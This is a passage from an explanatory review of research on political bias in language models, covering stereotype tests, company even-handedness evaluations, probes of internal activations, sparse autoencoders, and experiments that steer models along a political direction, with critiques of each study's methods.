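Changing the language often had the larger effect, though not for Llama 4 in Italian. The numbers are less precise than they look. Many of the study's smaller shifts are 0.083, the amount one changed answer would produce if one side of the economic scale had 12 propositions. If so, switching to French changed about three of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers.

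"Implicit stereotype" may also be the wrong name for the effect. A model answering in Czech draws more on text by Czech writers, so it may reproduce their opinions rather than a stereotype about them. Translation can also change how agreeable a proposition sounds, and multilingual annotators checked only a subset of the translations.

Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of invented people, including their politics, religion and job. The prompt either stated the person's gender, race or generation or gave a name that suggested it. The models made most of these people liberal. GPT-4o mini did so for 99.8% of those with men's names and all of those with women's names.

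The main exception was Baby Boomers. When the prompt named that generation, Llama 3.1 70B made every person conservative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90% and Command R+ 78%, but GPT-4o mini only 18%. A name typical of the generation had a much weaker effect, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share falling to 26%. Command R+ also made 70% of men but 18% of women conservative, and 60% of White people but no Black people.

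These results show that models can use age, gender and race to guess a person's politics, much as Lee and colleagues found with posts by real people. They do not show that GPT-4o mini would estimate that nearly all Americans are liberal, because a model asked 50 times for one plausible person may give its most likely answer nearly every time. For example, the same model made 48% of the people with men's names graphic designers.

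### When a model reasons before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could give them a chance to notice a stereotype and avoid it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with Bai and colleagues' sorting task. They used 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each one 50 times with and without reasoning. The average scores were:

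| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Its score for associating men with careers fell from 0.995 to 0.028. For OpenAI, they compared two models that may differ in more than reasoning. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the researchers told the model to think step by step but also to include no additional text, so it had nowhere to write the steps.

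Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens every learned association or only those about social groups. They used words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear alongside positive or negative words. "Restore" tends to appear with words such as "peace" and "health", and "cause" with words such as "damage" and "illness". When asked directly, the models rated four words like "restore" and four like "cause" about equally. In the sorting task, however, they tended to pair the "restore" words with terms such as "joy" and the "cause" words with terms such as "greed". Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency.

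The most likely explanation, which Apsel and Jones also favour, is that reasoning helps a model apply values it learned in later training. Developers train models to avoid stereotypes about race and gender, but have no reason to train them to avoid linking "cause" with bad things. But the experiment used only eight target words, so it might have missed a small effect.

Neither experiment tested political associations. "Latte" is like "restore" in that its political leaning comes from the contexts it appears in, and developers probably don't train models to suppress it. Reasoning might therefore leave that leaning intact. An association between "Republican" and "dishonest" is more like the social stereotypes, because developers train models to treat the parties fairly, so reasoning might reduce it. These are guesses, but a researcher could test them by putting political words into the same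 prompt.

### Stable associations or reactions to wording

Different models in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed on the favoured party or leader in 94.6% of the comparisons about ordinary qualities, so the answers are not random. A stable association should also appear when researchers change the task, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kumar and colleagues' models strongly favoured Democrats, while trust was closer to "republican" in Abramski and colleagues' networks. The two studies give nearly opposite impressions. They used different models and measured different things, although both included models from Mistral and Anthropic.

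The effect of wording is even clearer in questions about the 2026 midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a study in which Convovo, a design studio, asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

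In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 people asked for voting advice through their own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers contained an outright recommendation. Wording may not explain the whole difference between these results and Convovo's, because OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, which it said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Still, a forced choice can bring out a strong preference that people almost never see in ordinary use.

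A follow-up question can also change the answer. In an example in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed a gender version of the sorting task, then immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings when the researcher asked whether it could be wrong. Forced-choice tests are therefore reasonable evidence of an association and its direction, but poor evidence of how strongly it affects ordinary answers.

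### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic run tests that are closer to everyday use, but they concentrate on political subjects. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unfairly, and refusing without good reason. The worst average among the older models was 0.138, for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

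OpenAI says its test included everyday social and cultural questions that "may appear apolitical". Its published example, "Are young moms happy?", is non-political in the sense that it mentions no party, politician or policy. But it is the neutral version of a question about family values, and the other versions are openly partisan. OpenAI's post gives no examples about subjects such as music or holidays.

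OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. The sample presumably included many non-political conversations, but the grader checked for the same five faults. A model could recommend Portland to one user and Omaha to another because of a political association without either answer containing any of those faults.

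Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair requests the same kind of help for opposing positions, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. A grading model judges whether the answers are similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The test also measures how often models refuse and how often they acknowledge the other side.

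Anthropic's main grader was its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raises a concern about self-grading. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite answers that didn't do what the user asked. Anthropic also found that reasoning did not significantly improve the Claude models' even-handedness, although with scores near 95% they had little room to improve.

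The scores have since risen. Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. In the site's own small test, Sonnet and Haiku gave even-handed answers on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs.

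Anthropic's test does not appear to include any non-political topics. According to its documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the company chose 150 topics, each with two opposing positions, from 60 politically salient categories. Some prompts request funny stories, but the stories still have to argue for a political position. Because the test pairs prompts from opposing political positions, it would not suit a question such as where to go on holiday, which has no such positions.

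## Finding political leaning in a model's internal activations

Researchers can download an open model and record its activations while it processes a sentence, which lets them look for a political leaning without asking the model for an opinion. They usually do this with a linear probe, a short formula that turns activations into a left-right score. Probes can predict a politician's voting record or party quite accurately, but it is unclear whether they detect a general left-right dimension or something else, such as party membership, subject matter or the reputation of a famous name. The text models in these studies have at most 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

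### How a probe turns activations into a score

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted their probes to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Each head produces 128 numbers per token. The probe for a head multiplies each of those numbers (x) by a weight (θ) and adds up the results:

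score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Suppose a head produced only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, and the probe's weights were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The score would be 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. On a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), that is moderately conservative.

To choose the weights, the researchers need examples whose true scores (y) they already know. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which finds the weights that make this total as small as possible:

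Σ (y − score)² + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₁₂₈²)

The first part adds up the squared errors over all examples. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a probe with 128 weights and only a few hundred examples can fit quirks of those examples and do worse on new ones.

The learned weights also define a political direction in activation space, along which the score rises fastest. It is much like the political axis for word vectors, but researchers learn it from labelled examples instead of building it from a few chosen words.

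### Politicians and news outlets

The examples were 552 prompts, one for the president and one for each politician who served in the US Congress of 2019–2021. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The true scores came from DW-NOMINATE, a scale that political scientists calculate from votes on bills. The researchers fitted each probe to half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

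They measured success with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the politicians in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The table gives the results for three models.

| Model | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe | Best probe with scrambled scores | 32 best probes averaged | Same 32 on news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.152 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
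| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes were small neural networks that could combine the numbers in more flexible ways. They did little or no better than the linear probes, which suggests that linear probes capture most of the information. The researchers also shuffled the voting scores among the politicians and fitted new probes. The correlation fell to about 0.15, so the strong results do not come merely from having 1,024 heads to choose from.

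A correlation of 0.85 may still reflect party more than ideology. Suppose the two parties were equal in size and every Democrat voted to the left of every Republican, which is nearly true of recent Congresses. Predicting only each politician's party would then give a rank correlation of 0.87, or 0.75 with random variation added within each party. The headline figures therefore do not show that the probes can distinguish a moderate Democrat from a progressive one. Separate correlations for each party would be a better test.

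Memorization is another possible explanation. The prompts contain little except a name, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the voting scores probably appeared in the models' training text. They therefore tried the same probes on policy essays that the models wrote without naming a politician. A passage about the benefits of immigration scored as liberal, and one describing abortion as ending a human life scored as conservative. These are only illustrative examples, and the researchers left systematic evaluation to future work.

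The news outlets provide a stronger test. The researchers gave the models 400 prompts of the form "[outlet] reported that" and applied the probes fitted on politicians without refitting them. They compared the scores with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which uses panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. An outlet has no party or voting record, so correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 show that the probes detect something that politicians and outlets share. But the test still depends on names, and the models' training data presumably describes Fox News as conservative many times. The shared information may be political reputation, which non-political things such as lattes can also have.

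The same probes worked much less well outside the United States. Across 411 political parties from many countries, the correlation for Llama 2 was 0.53. It was 0.92 for New Zealand and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but negative for some countries. The model may have less information about those countries' parties, or the American left-right scale may not fit their politics.

### Predicting party from a single tweet

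Tam avoided the problem of names in the prompt by giving Llama 3.1 8B only the text of 190,491 tweets that sitting members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. At each layer, Tam fitted a logistic regression probe, which computes a weighted sum like the one above but converts it into a probability that the tweet's author is a Republican.

Tam measured the probes by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC climbed from as low as 0.53 in the earliest layers to about 0.92 at layer 14, then rose slowly to 0.945 by the end. Tam concentrated on layer 18, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for a change there to affect the output. The AUC at that layer was also 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets not used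 to fit the probe.

A simpler way to find a political direction is to subtract the average activations for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican ones. At layer 18, this gave an AUC of only 0.715. Tam interprets the gap between this method and a probe as a sign that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension, but a single dimension could produce it too. Suppose each tweet had two activation numbers. The first is its party (1 for Republican, −1 for Democratic) plus its length, and the second is just its length. The parties' averages would differ only in the first number, so the simple method would use only that number and confuse long Democratic tweets with Republican ones. A probe would learn to subtract the second number from the first, leaving only party. The gap shows that the political signal overlaps with other information, whether or not it has several dimensions.

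Some of the probe's success could also come from the habits of individual politicians, who repeat slogans, hashtags and the names of local places. These habits would improve the probe's score if it was tested on politicians whose other tweets were used to fit it. Testing it only on politicians with no tweets in the training data would rule this out.

When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and many of the tweets contain no politics, such as Republican senator Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" every December, but these facts do not fully explain the gap. If the scores followed bell curves with each party's average and spread, a simple cut-off would sort roughly 84% of the tweets correctly. The activations therefore seem to contain more information about party than the model's answers show. The comparison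 is a little unfair to the model, because the probe was trained on a huge number of labelled congressional tweets, while the model answered without any labelled examples.

### What the political direction contains

A probe's single score doesn't show what produced it. Looking at individual activation numbers may not help much, because researchers have often found that one number responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis for why, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

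A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to separate those concepts. Its encoder converts the activations into a new set of numbers, called features, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from them. *Position* (2025) explains that an ordinary autoencoder can compress data by using fewer numbers than the original. A sparse autoencoder can use more, but only a few of them can be non-zero for any input. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent one recognizable thing.

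*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a standard version of the quantity that training tries to minimize:

(squared error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the features' absolute values)

The second term pushes most of the features towards zero. This term was too weak in Tam's first autoencoders, which expanded the 4,096 activation numbers into 32,768 features but left more than 27,000 of them active on average. Tam switched to a design that allows only 64 active features at a time. A probe fitted to those features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the original activations, so the autoencoder kept most of the partisan information.

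Tam then took the ten features with the largest weights in that probe and read the 30 tweets that activated each one most strongly. Five of the features had a recognizable political theme:

| Feature | Theme of its strongest tweets | Party of those tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration, on subjects such as tax collection and immigration | 30 of 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Voting rights and democracy | 30 of 30 Democratic |
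| 27699 | Republican opposition messages | 30 of 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 of 30 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, including abortion and guns | 28 of 30 Democratic |

The other five were harder to interpret. One responded to heated language from either side, and its top tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

These results suggest that the political direction partly measures subject matter. Republicans tweeted more about inflation, so a tweet about inflation may score to the right even if a Democrat wrote it. The direction probably also reflects the period, since attacks on the administration would come mostly from Democrats under a Republican president. The themes are Tam's interpretation of the tweets, and another reader might name them differently. As one would expect from politicians' tweets, none of the five themes concerns music, food or other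 everyday tastes, so the autoencoder results provide little evidence about where the model would place something like a latte on the political direction.

### One line or several

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left-right line mixes up different kinds of politics. They point to France's National Front, a party that people usually place on the far right but whose economic policies lean left. They divided politics into four dimensions, based on an online questionnaire called 8values:

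| Dimension | Left | Right | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

The researchers collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each. They fitted linear probes for each of four dimensions in eight open models. The best accuracy, averaged over the dimensions, ranged from 92% to 96%, depending on the model. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in how GPT-4o imitates the two sides.

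The researchers also found a direction for each dimension with another method, which looks for the main pattern of variation between left and right statements. They then compared these directions using cosine similarity. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28, it had fallen to −0.17. In the early layers, then, measuring political leaning along a single line could confuse support for redistribution with support for censorship.

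The overlap may come largely from shared vocabulary. The researchers list "regulation" as an example keyword for both economic equality and civil authority. A statement in favour of regulating banks shares words with one in favour of regulating speech, and early layers depend more on the words themselves. If vocabulary explains the overlap, the later layers separate two meanings of "regulation", and the similarity in early layers is weak evidence about ideology.

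The better argument for several dimensions is that the four specialized probes remained accurate on statements from other sources, while a single left-right probe became less accurate. However, the specialized probes had an advantage because some of the test statements came from the 8values questionnaire, which also supplied the definitions of the four dimensions.

The labels are debatable too. On the civil dimension, which includes guns, liberty counts as left-wing, but an American conservative who defends gun ownership is arguing for liberty. Accuracy was lowest on this dimension in all eight models, perhaps because of conflicts like this.

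Models' answers suggest that the dimensions are linked. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), prompts that pushed a model in a political direction moved its answers along more than one axis. The model could still have a separate internal direction for each subject. American parties bundle their positions on taxes, religion and immigration, so a model trained on American text could learn that these positions go together. A single left-right line may then describe US politicians well but everyday tastes poorly. Yoga, for example, might be associated with progressive social values but not with any view on taxes.

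### Political leaning in photographs

The closest probing evidence on non-political things comes from images. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, used Qwen3-VL, which accepts both text and images. The model divides an image into patches and converts them into tokens, which pass through the same layers as words. Zhang used Kim and colleagues' method to fit probes to prompts naming politicians, then applied those probes to the image tokens. Zhang told the model only to describe each image in one sentence. An image's position on the left-right line was the average score of all its tokens.

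Zhang started with official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The probes' scores correlated at 0.54 with the politicians' voting records, and the difference between the parties was greatest around eye level. Zhang suggests that the model may recognize some of the politicians, whose names the probes were trained on. Demographics could also contribute, because Democrats in that Congress included many more women and people of colour than Republicans did. A probe that responded to gender or race would therefore score the portraits somewhat correctly without detecting politics.

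Zhang next tested 1,367 images that members of Congress had posted on Twitter, including rallies, crowds, memes and informal photographs. Each member's average score across their images had a correlation of 0.58 with their voting record. This test is broader than the one with portraits, but most of the images come from political life, and some contain slogans or other text that the model can read.

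Finally, Zhang applied the probe to 25,000 generic photographs from Unsplash, a stock-photo site. These scenes stood out at each end:

- **Left:** dense cities, large and diverse crowds, environmental protests, LGBTQ symbols, public transport and bohemian clothes.
- **Right:** open countryside, herds of cattle, cowboys, petrol stations, heavy infrastructure and traditional Americana.

Unlike protests, buses and herds of cattle are not openly political, so the rural-urban pattern suggests that the model associates ordinary scenes with the same political axis as politicians' names. The pattern also fits the earlier finding that American cities with more pickup trucks than sedans usually vote Republican.

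Zhang describes this result as qualitative and a source of hypotheses. The photographs have no political labels to check the scores against, and the thesis doesn't count how many city or country scenes scored in the expected direction. Any line through the activations will have some photographs at each end, and the difference between city and countryside is so obvious that it might appear along many lines unrelated to politics. Researchers could test this by fitting probes to scrambled voting scores, as Kim and colleagues did for text, and checking whether the buses and cattle still fall at opposite ends.

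### Information that may not affect the answer

Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, found a mismatch between models' activations and their answers. They used tweets that people had labelled left, centre or right on twelve political subjects, such as military force. In plots of the activations for two of these subjects, the three groups of tweets fell roughly in order along one direction. But when asked to label the tweets, Qwen 2.5 7B answered "left" almost every time.

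The researchers then used the activations to adjust the probabilities of the three answers, without changing the model. They fitted this correction to 20% of the labelled tweets. Accuracy rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen, and from 47% to 67% for Llama 3 8B. Some of the improvement may come from learning which labels are most common for each subject. But a measure that weights rare and common labels equally also improved, by 12 to 13 points, so the activations probably contained political information that the models' answers did not reflect.

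Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found another mismatch. Tam used the direction fitted to tweets at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B to score 84 unfinished sentences. Most concerned politics, history or science, but a few were not obviously political, such as "The best way to cook a steak is". The average score was 0.169, and almost all scores were on the Republican side of zero. Yet the model's answers were balanced and usually included arguments from both sides.

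The scores probably don't reflect a hidden conservative leaning. Tweets by Republican politicians scored only 0.080 on average, so the average prompt appeared to be twice as far to the right as they were. The prompts are unfinished sentences, which probably differ from tweets in ways that shift the score, so zero probably marks the political centre only for tweets. Kim and colleagues' probes may have a similar problem. They gave slightly conservative average scores to the models' essays on political issues, although GPT-4o rated the models' statements on the same issues as somewhat liberal. To measure where "latte" falls on such a direction, it is therefore better to compare its score with that of "espresso" in the same sentence than with zero.

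Tam also scored the same 84 prompts in a version of Llama from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Its scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, whereas the finished model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388. The earlier model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the think tank's own voice, while the finished one described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The five recognizable political features were sometimes active in the earlier model but never in the finished one.

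Tam concludes that the later training disconnected the political direction from the output. But the range of scores is narrower, so if the scores and the answers both became more moderate, the direction may still affect the answers with a weaker signal. Comparing the two models on this scale is also risky, because Tam fitted the direction to the finished model and cautions against reading the earlier model's scores as political.

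Llama 2 provides the clearest sign that a model's activations can contain a readable political signal that the model does not use. One of its ten best attention heads for predicting voting records is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84. Yet when Kim and colleagues altered heads in layers 22 to 32, the political leaning of the model's statements hardly changed.

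## What changes when the political direction is altered

When researchers push a model's activations along a political direction while it writes, its answers about politics usually change, often towards the side they pushed it to. There is much less evidence about other subjects. It comes mainly from five questions that Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B, and only two of the answers changed in a way that clearly matched the push.

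### How steering and ablation work

Steering means adding some of the political direction to a model's activations. Let h be the list of activations at one layer and w the political direction, scaled to a length of 1. For each token that the model writes, the researcher replaces h with:

h + αw

The size of α determines how strong the push is. Its sign determines the political direction, which in most of these studies is left for negative values and right for positive ones. The later layers then process the altered numbers as usual.

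Ablation removes whatever the activations already contain along the direction. The product h · w gives their current position on it, so the researcher subtracts exactly that amount:

h − (h · w)w

Suppose h is (2, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8). The position of h along w is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8), whose position is 3. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose position is 0. Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to w.

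The same value of α can correspond to very different changes in different studies. Kim and colleagues altered between 16 and 96 attention heads at once and multiplied each push by the usual variation in that head's activations. They used strengths from −30 to 30, because stronger pushes made the text incoherent.

Tam altered all of layer 18 and describes the strength of the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one description, the push is 15% to 30% of the length of the activation vector. If that length were 10, the weakest push would move the score by 1.5, a drastic change about nine times the gap between the average Democratic tweet and the average Republican one. In the other description, the push is proportional to the activations' existing position on the direction. For a typical prompt with a score of 0.169, a 15% push would then move the score by 0.025, a very small change.

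### Political prompts

Kim and colleagues collected 1,134 statements from three models on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each statement was, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. When the researchers altered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between the strength of the steering and the rating was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on a law and a strike that came after Llama 2's training data ended, so it did not depend on the model having read partisan arguments about those events.

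Tam tested the model on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system. When pushed right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the warning to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, a quotation Tam could not trace. The model also invented statements by the public health official Anthony Fauci when pushed left and by the physician Marc Siegel when pushed right. The direction therefore seems connected to information about who speaks for each side. However, ablation also produced a made-up newspaper byline, so the model can invent sources without a push towards either party.

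The effects were less regular than the Medicare example suggests. The leftward and rightward pushes both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. A leftward push on the topic of adding seats to the Supreme Court produced an invented quotation in which Barack Obama called the idea a "grave threat" to democracy, although most supporters of the idea are Democrats. Tam acknowledges in a companion paper that a push sometimes moved the text in the opposite direction. Neither paper reports how many of the 150 answers moved as expected, so it is unclear how common these reversals were.

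Ablation was unreliable too. With ablation, the model neutrally described Bernie Sanders as a senator for Vermont, but it called Medicare for All a step back for "physician autonomy", a conservative argument. Tam suggests that some political information may lie outside the one direction or may reappear in later layers. A simpler explanation may be that ablation sets the score to zero, well below the typical score of Tam's 84 unfinished sentences. This would shift such a prompt left by about the distance between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. Replacing the score with the average for similar prompts would be a fairer way to remove political information.

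### Five questions without political content

Tam also steered the model at the weakest setting, 0.15, on five questions that mention no party, politician or policy. The table summarises the answers.

| Question | Push to the left | Push to the right | Tam's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the American Dream mean today? | A book by Ta-Nehisi Coates about the brutal treatment of people of colour | An episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, about liberty | Changed |
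| Which US locations are best to move to? | Austin, Portland, Denver, Seattle | Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City, Tulsa | Changed |
| What is the biggest challenge for young people? | Social media, mental health, climate change, economic uncertainty | Affordable housing, good education, jobs that pay a living wage | Changed |
| What car should I buy? | Honda CR-V | Tesla Model 3, Toyota Prius | Unaffected |
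| What is the best energy source for a home? | Electricity, natural gas, solar | Electricity, natural gas, solar | Unaffected |

The answers about the American Dream changed as expected, but that question is already close to politics. The answers about young people also changed, but in no obvious political direction. One phrase that appeared after a push to the right, "a living wage", is if anything associated with the American left.

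The relocation question is therefore the best evidence of spread, because it is an ordinary request for advice and the leftward and rightward answers had no city in common. The leftward answer praised Austin's music scene and technology industry, and Portland's food trucks, craft breweries and eco-friendly atmosphere. The rightward answer ranked cities by affordability and cited a moving-cost calculator from the rental company U-Haul. A user who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that politics had influenced it.

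The push may have produced these lists because the model associates the cities themselves with the left or right. Or it may have changed what the model took "best" to mean, from an interesting place to live to a cheap one. Asking for the cheapest cities under both pushes would help to separate these explanations, because the lists should then be similar if only the meaning of "best" had changed.

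A third explanation is that the probe may have learned to associate places with parties. The tweets that defined the direction came from members of Congress, who often write about the places they represent. In the years the tweets cover, nearly all of Oklahoma's and Nebraska's members were Republicans, while Portland's and Seattle's were Democrats. If the probe learned that mentions of Oklahoma predict a Republican author, pushing the model to the right would partly push it towards Oklahoma. That would be a much narrower effect than a general link between politics and taste. Fitting the probe to tweets with the place names removed would test this explanation.

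### The missing comparisons

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question even without steering. Tam shows one answer for each push and reports no counts from repeated runs. Tam also shows no unsteered answers to these five questions for comparison.

Tam judged the car question unaffected, but the leftward answer recommended a Honda SUV while the rightward one listed electric and hybrid cars. That is a substantial difference, and it runs against the American stereotype. Tam presumably set it aside because it made no political sense. But if answers can differ this much for reasons unrelated to politics, some of the differences that do make political sense may also be accidental. Deciding what counts as a change before seeing the answers, or having people judge them without knowing which push produced them, would avoid this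 problem.

Tam concludes that the direction affects only "culturally loaded" questions. The car and energy answers fit this explanation badly. The ratio of sedans to pickup trucks predicts how American cities vote, and people argue about solar power and natural gas along party lines. If cultural associations were enough for steering to work, these answers should have been among the easiest to change.

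The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random direction. Pushing the model in any direction disturbs it and may change which cities it names. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) includes this check for a direction that makes Google's Gemma 2 9B use more analogies. The learned direction raised one measure of this behaviour from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it unchanged.

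Random pushes can also change a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes experiments that switched models between Chinese and English. The learned direction had a stronger effect than random pushes, but random pushes also moved some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. A random push might likewise move a relocation list towards the cities the model mentions most often.

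A better experiment would repeat the relocation question a few hundred times each with no steering, steering left, steering right, and steering in a random direction. If Omaha appeared in 5% of unsteered answers, 6% of randomly steered answers and 60% of answers steered right, that would be strong evidence of spread to non-political topics. I would be surprised if chance explained all of the difference between Tam's two lists, because they fit the political stereotypes well, but two lists are too few to establish how large or reliable the effect is.

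### Judging, voting and rewriting

Zhang tested whether Kim and colleagues' steering method affects tasks other than stating an opinion. GPT-4o mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the style of members of Congress, on six subjects including abortion and the border wall. Zhang then steered three models left or right and asked them whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative.

Llama 2 called most of the neutral or mildly partisan statements conservative when pushed strongly to the left, and many of the same statements liberal when pushed strongly to the right. The table gives the correlation between the push and the average label for each number of attention heads Zhang altered. A negative correlation means that pushing the model left made it call more statements conservative.

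| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Llama 2 is consistent, Qwen is mostly consistent, and Llama 3.1 usually shows the opposite pattern. The correlations are less impressive than they look because each one summarises only seven average labels, one for each strength. A value near −1 indicates a steady trend, but not necessarily a large one.

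Zhang compares the result for Llama 2 and Qwen to confirmation bias in people: the model judges a statement relative to its own position, so a model pushed to the left would see the centre as conservative. For Llama 3.1, Zhang suggests that later training merged the model's representation of ideology with its perception of bias. Another possibility is that the push to the left made Llama 3.1 more likely to write the word "liberal", whatever the statement said. This cannot explain the results for Llama 2 and Qwen, whose labels moved the other way.

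Simulated votes were much harder to change. Zhang told each model to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether it would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Answering as a liberal, all three models chose Biden at every strength of the intervention. For the conservative persona, a push to the right slightly increased support for Trump in Llama 3.1 and Qwen but made a vote for Biden more likely in Llama 2.

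Zhang thinks that training for helpful and socially acceptable answers may have favoured Biden, but notes that the persona may outweigh the steering. The second explanation seems sufficient for the liberal persona, because the prompt nearly determines the answer. It doesn't explain why steering a conservative persona further right would produce more votes for Biden. Asking the question without a persona would show whether the steering itself has a consistent effect on votes.

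In the third task, Zhang asked the model for politically neutral versions of the statements. For one about students' privacy and safety, the model without steering produced a bland sentence about balancing privacy with inclusion. Strong steering to the left added a passage about "systemic oppression and discrimination". With equally strong steering to the right, the model emphasised individuals' actions and preferences, then became incoherent. GPT-5 also rated the rewrites as less neutral under strong steering in either direction. So steering can override an explicit instruction to be neutral, though at the highest strength it may also damage the writing.

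### Steered pictures

Zhang also steered Janus-Pro, a model that generates pictures one token at a time, much as it generates text. Zhang could therefore add a political direction learned from text while the model was generating an image.

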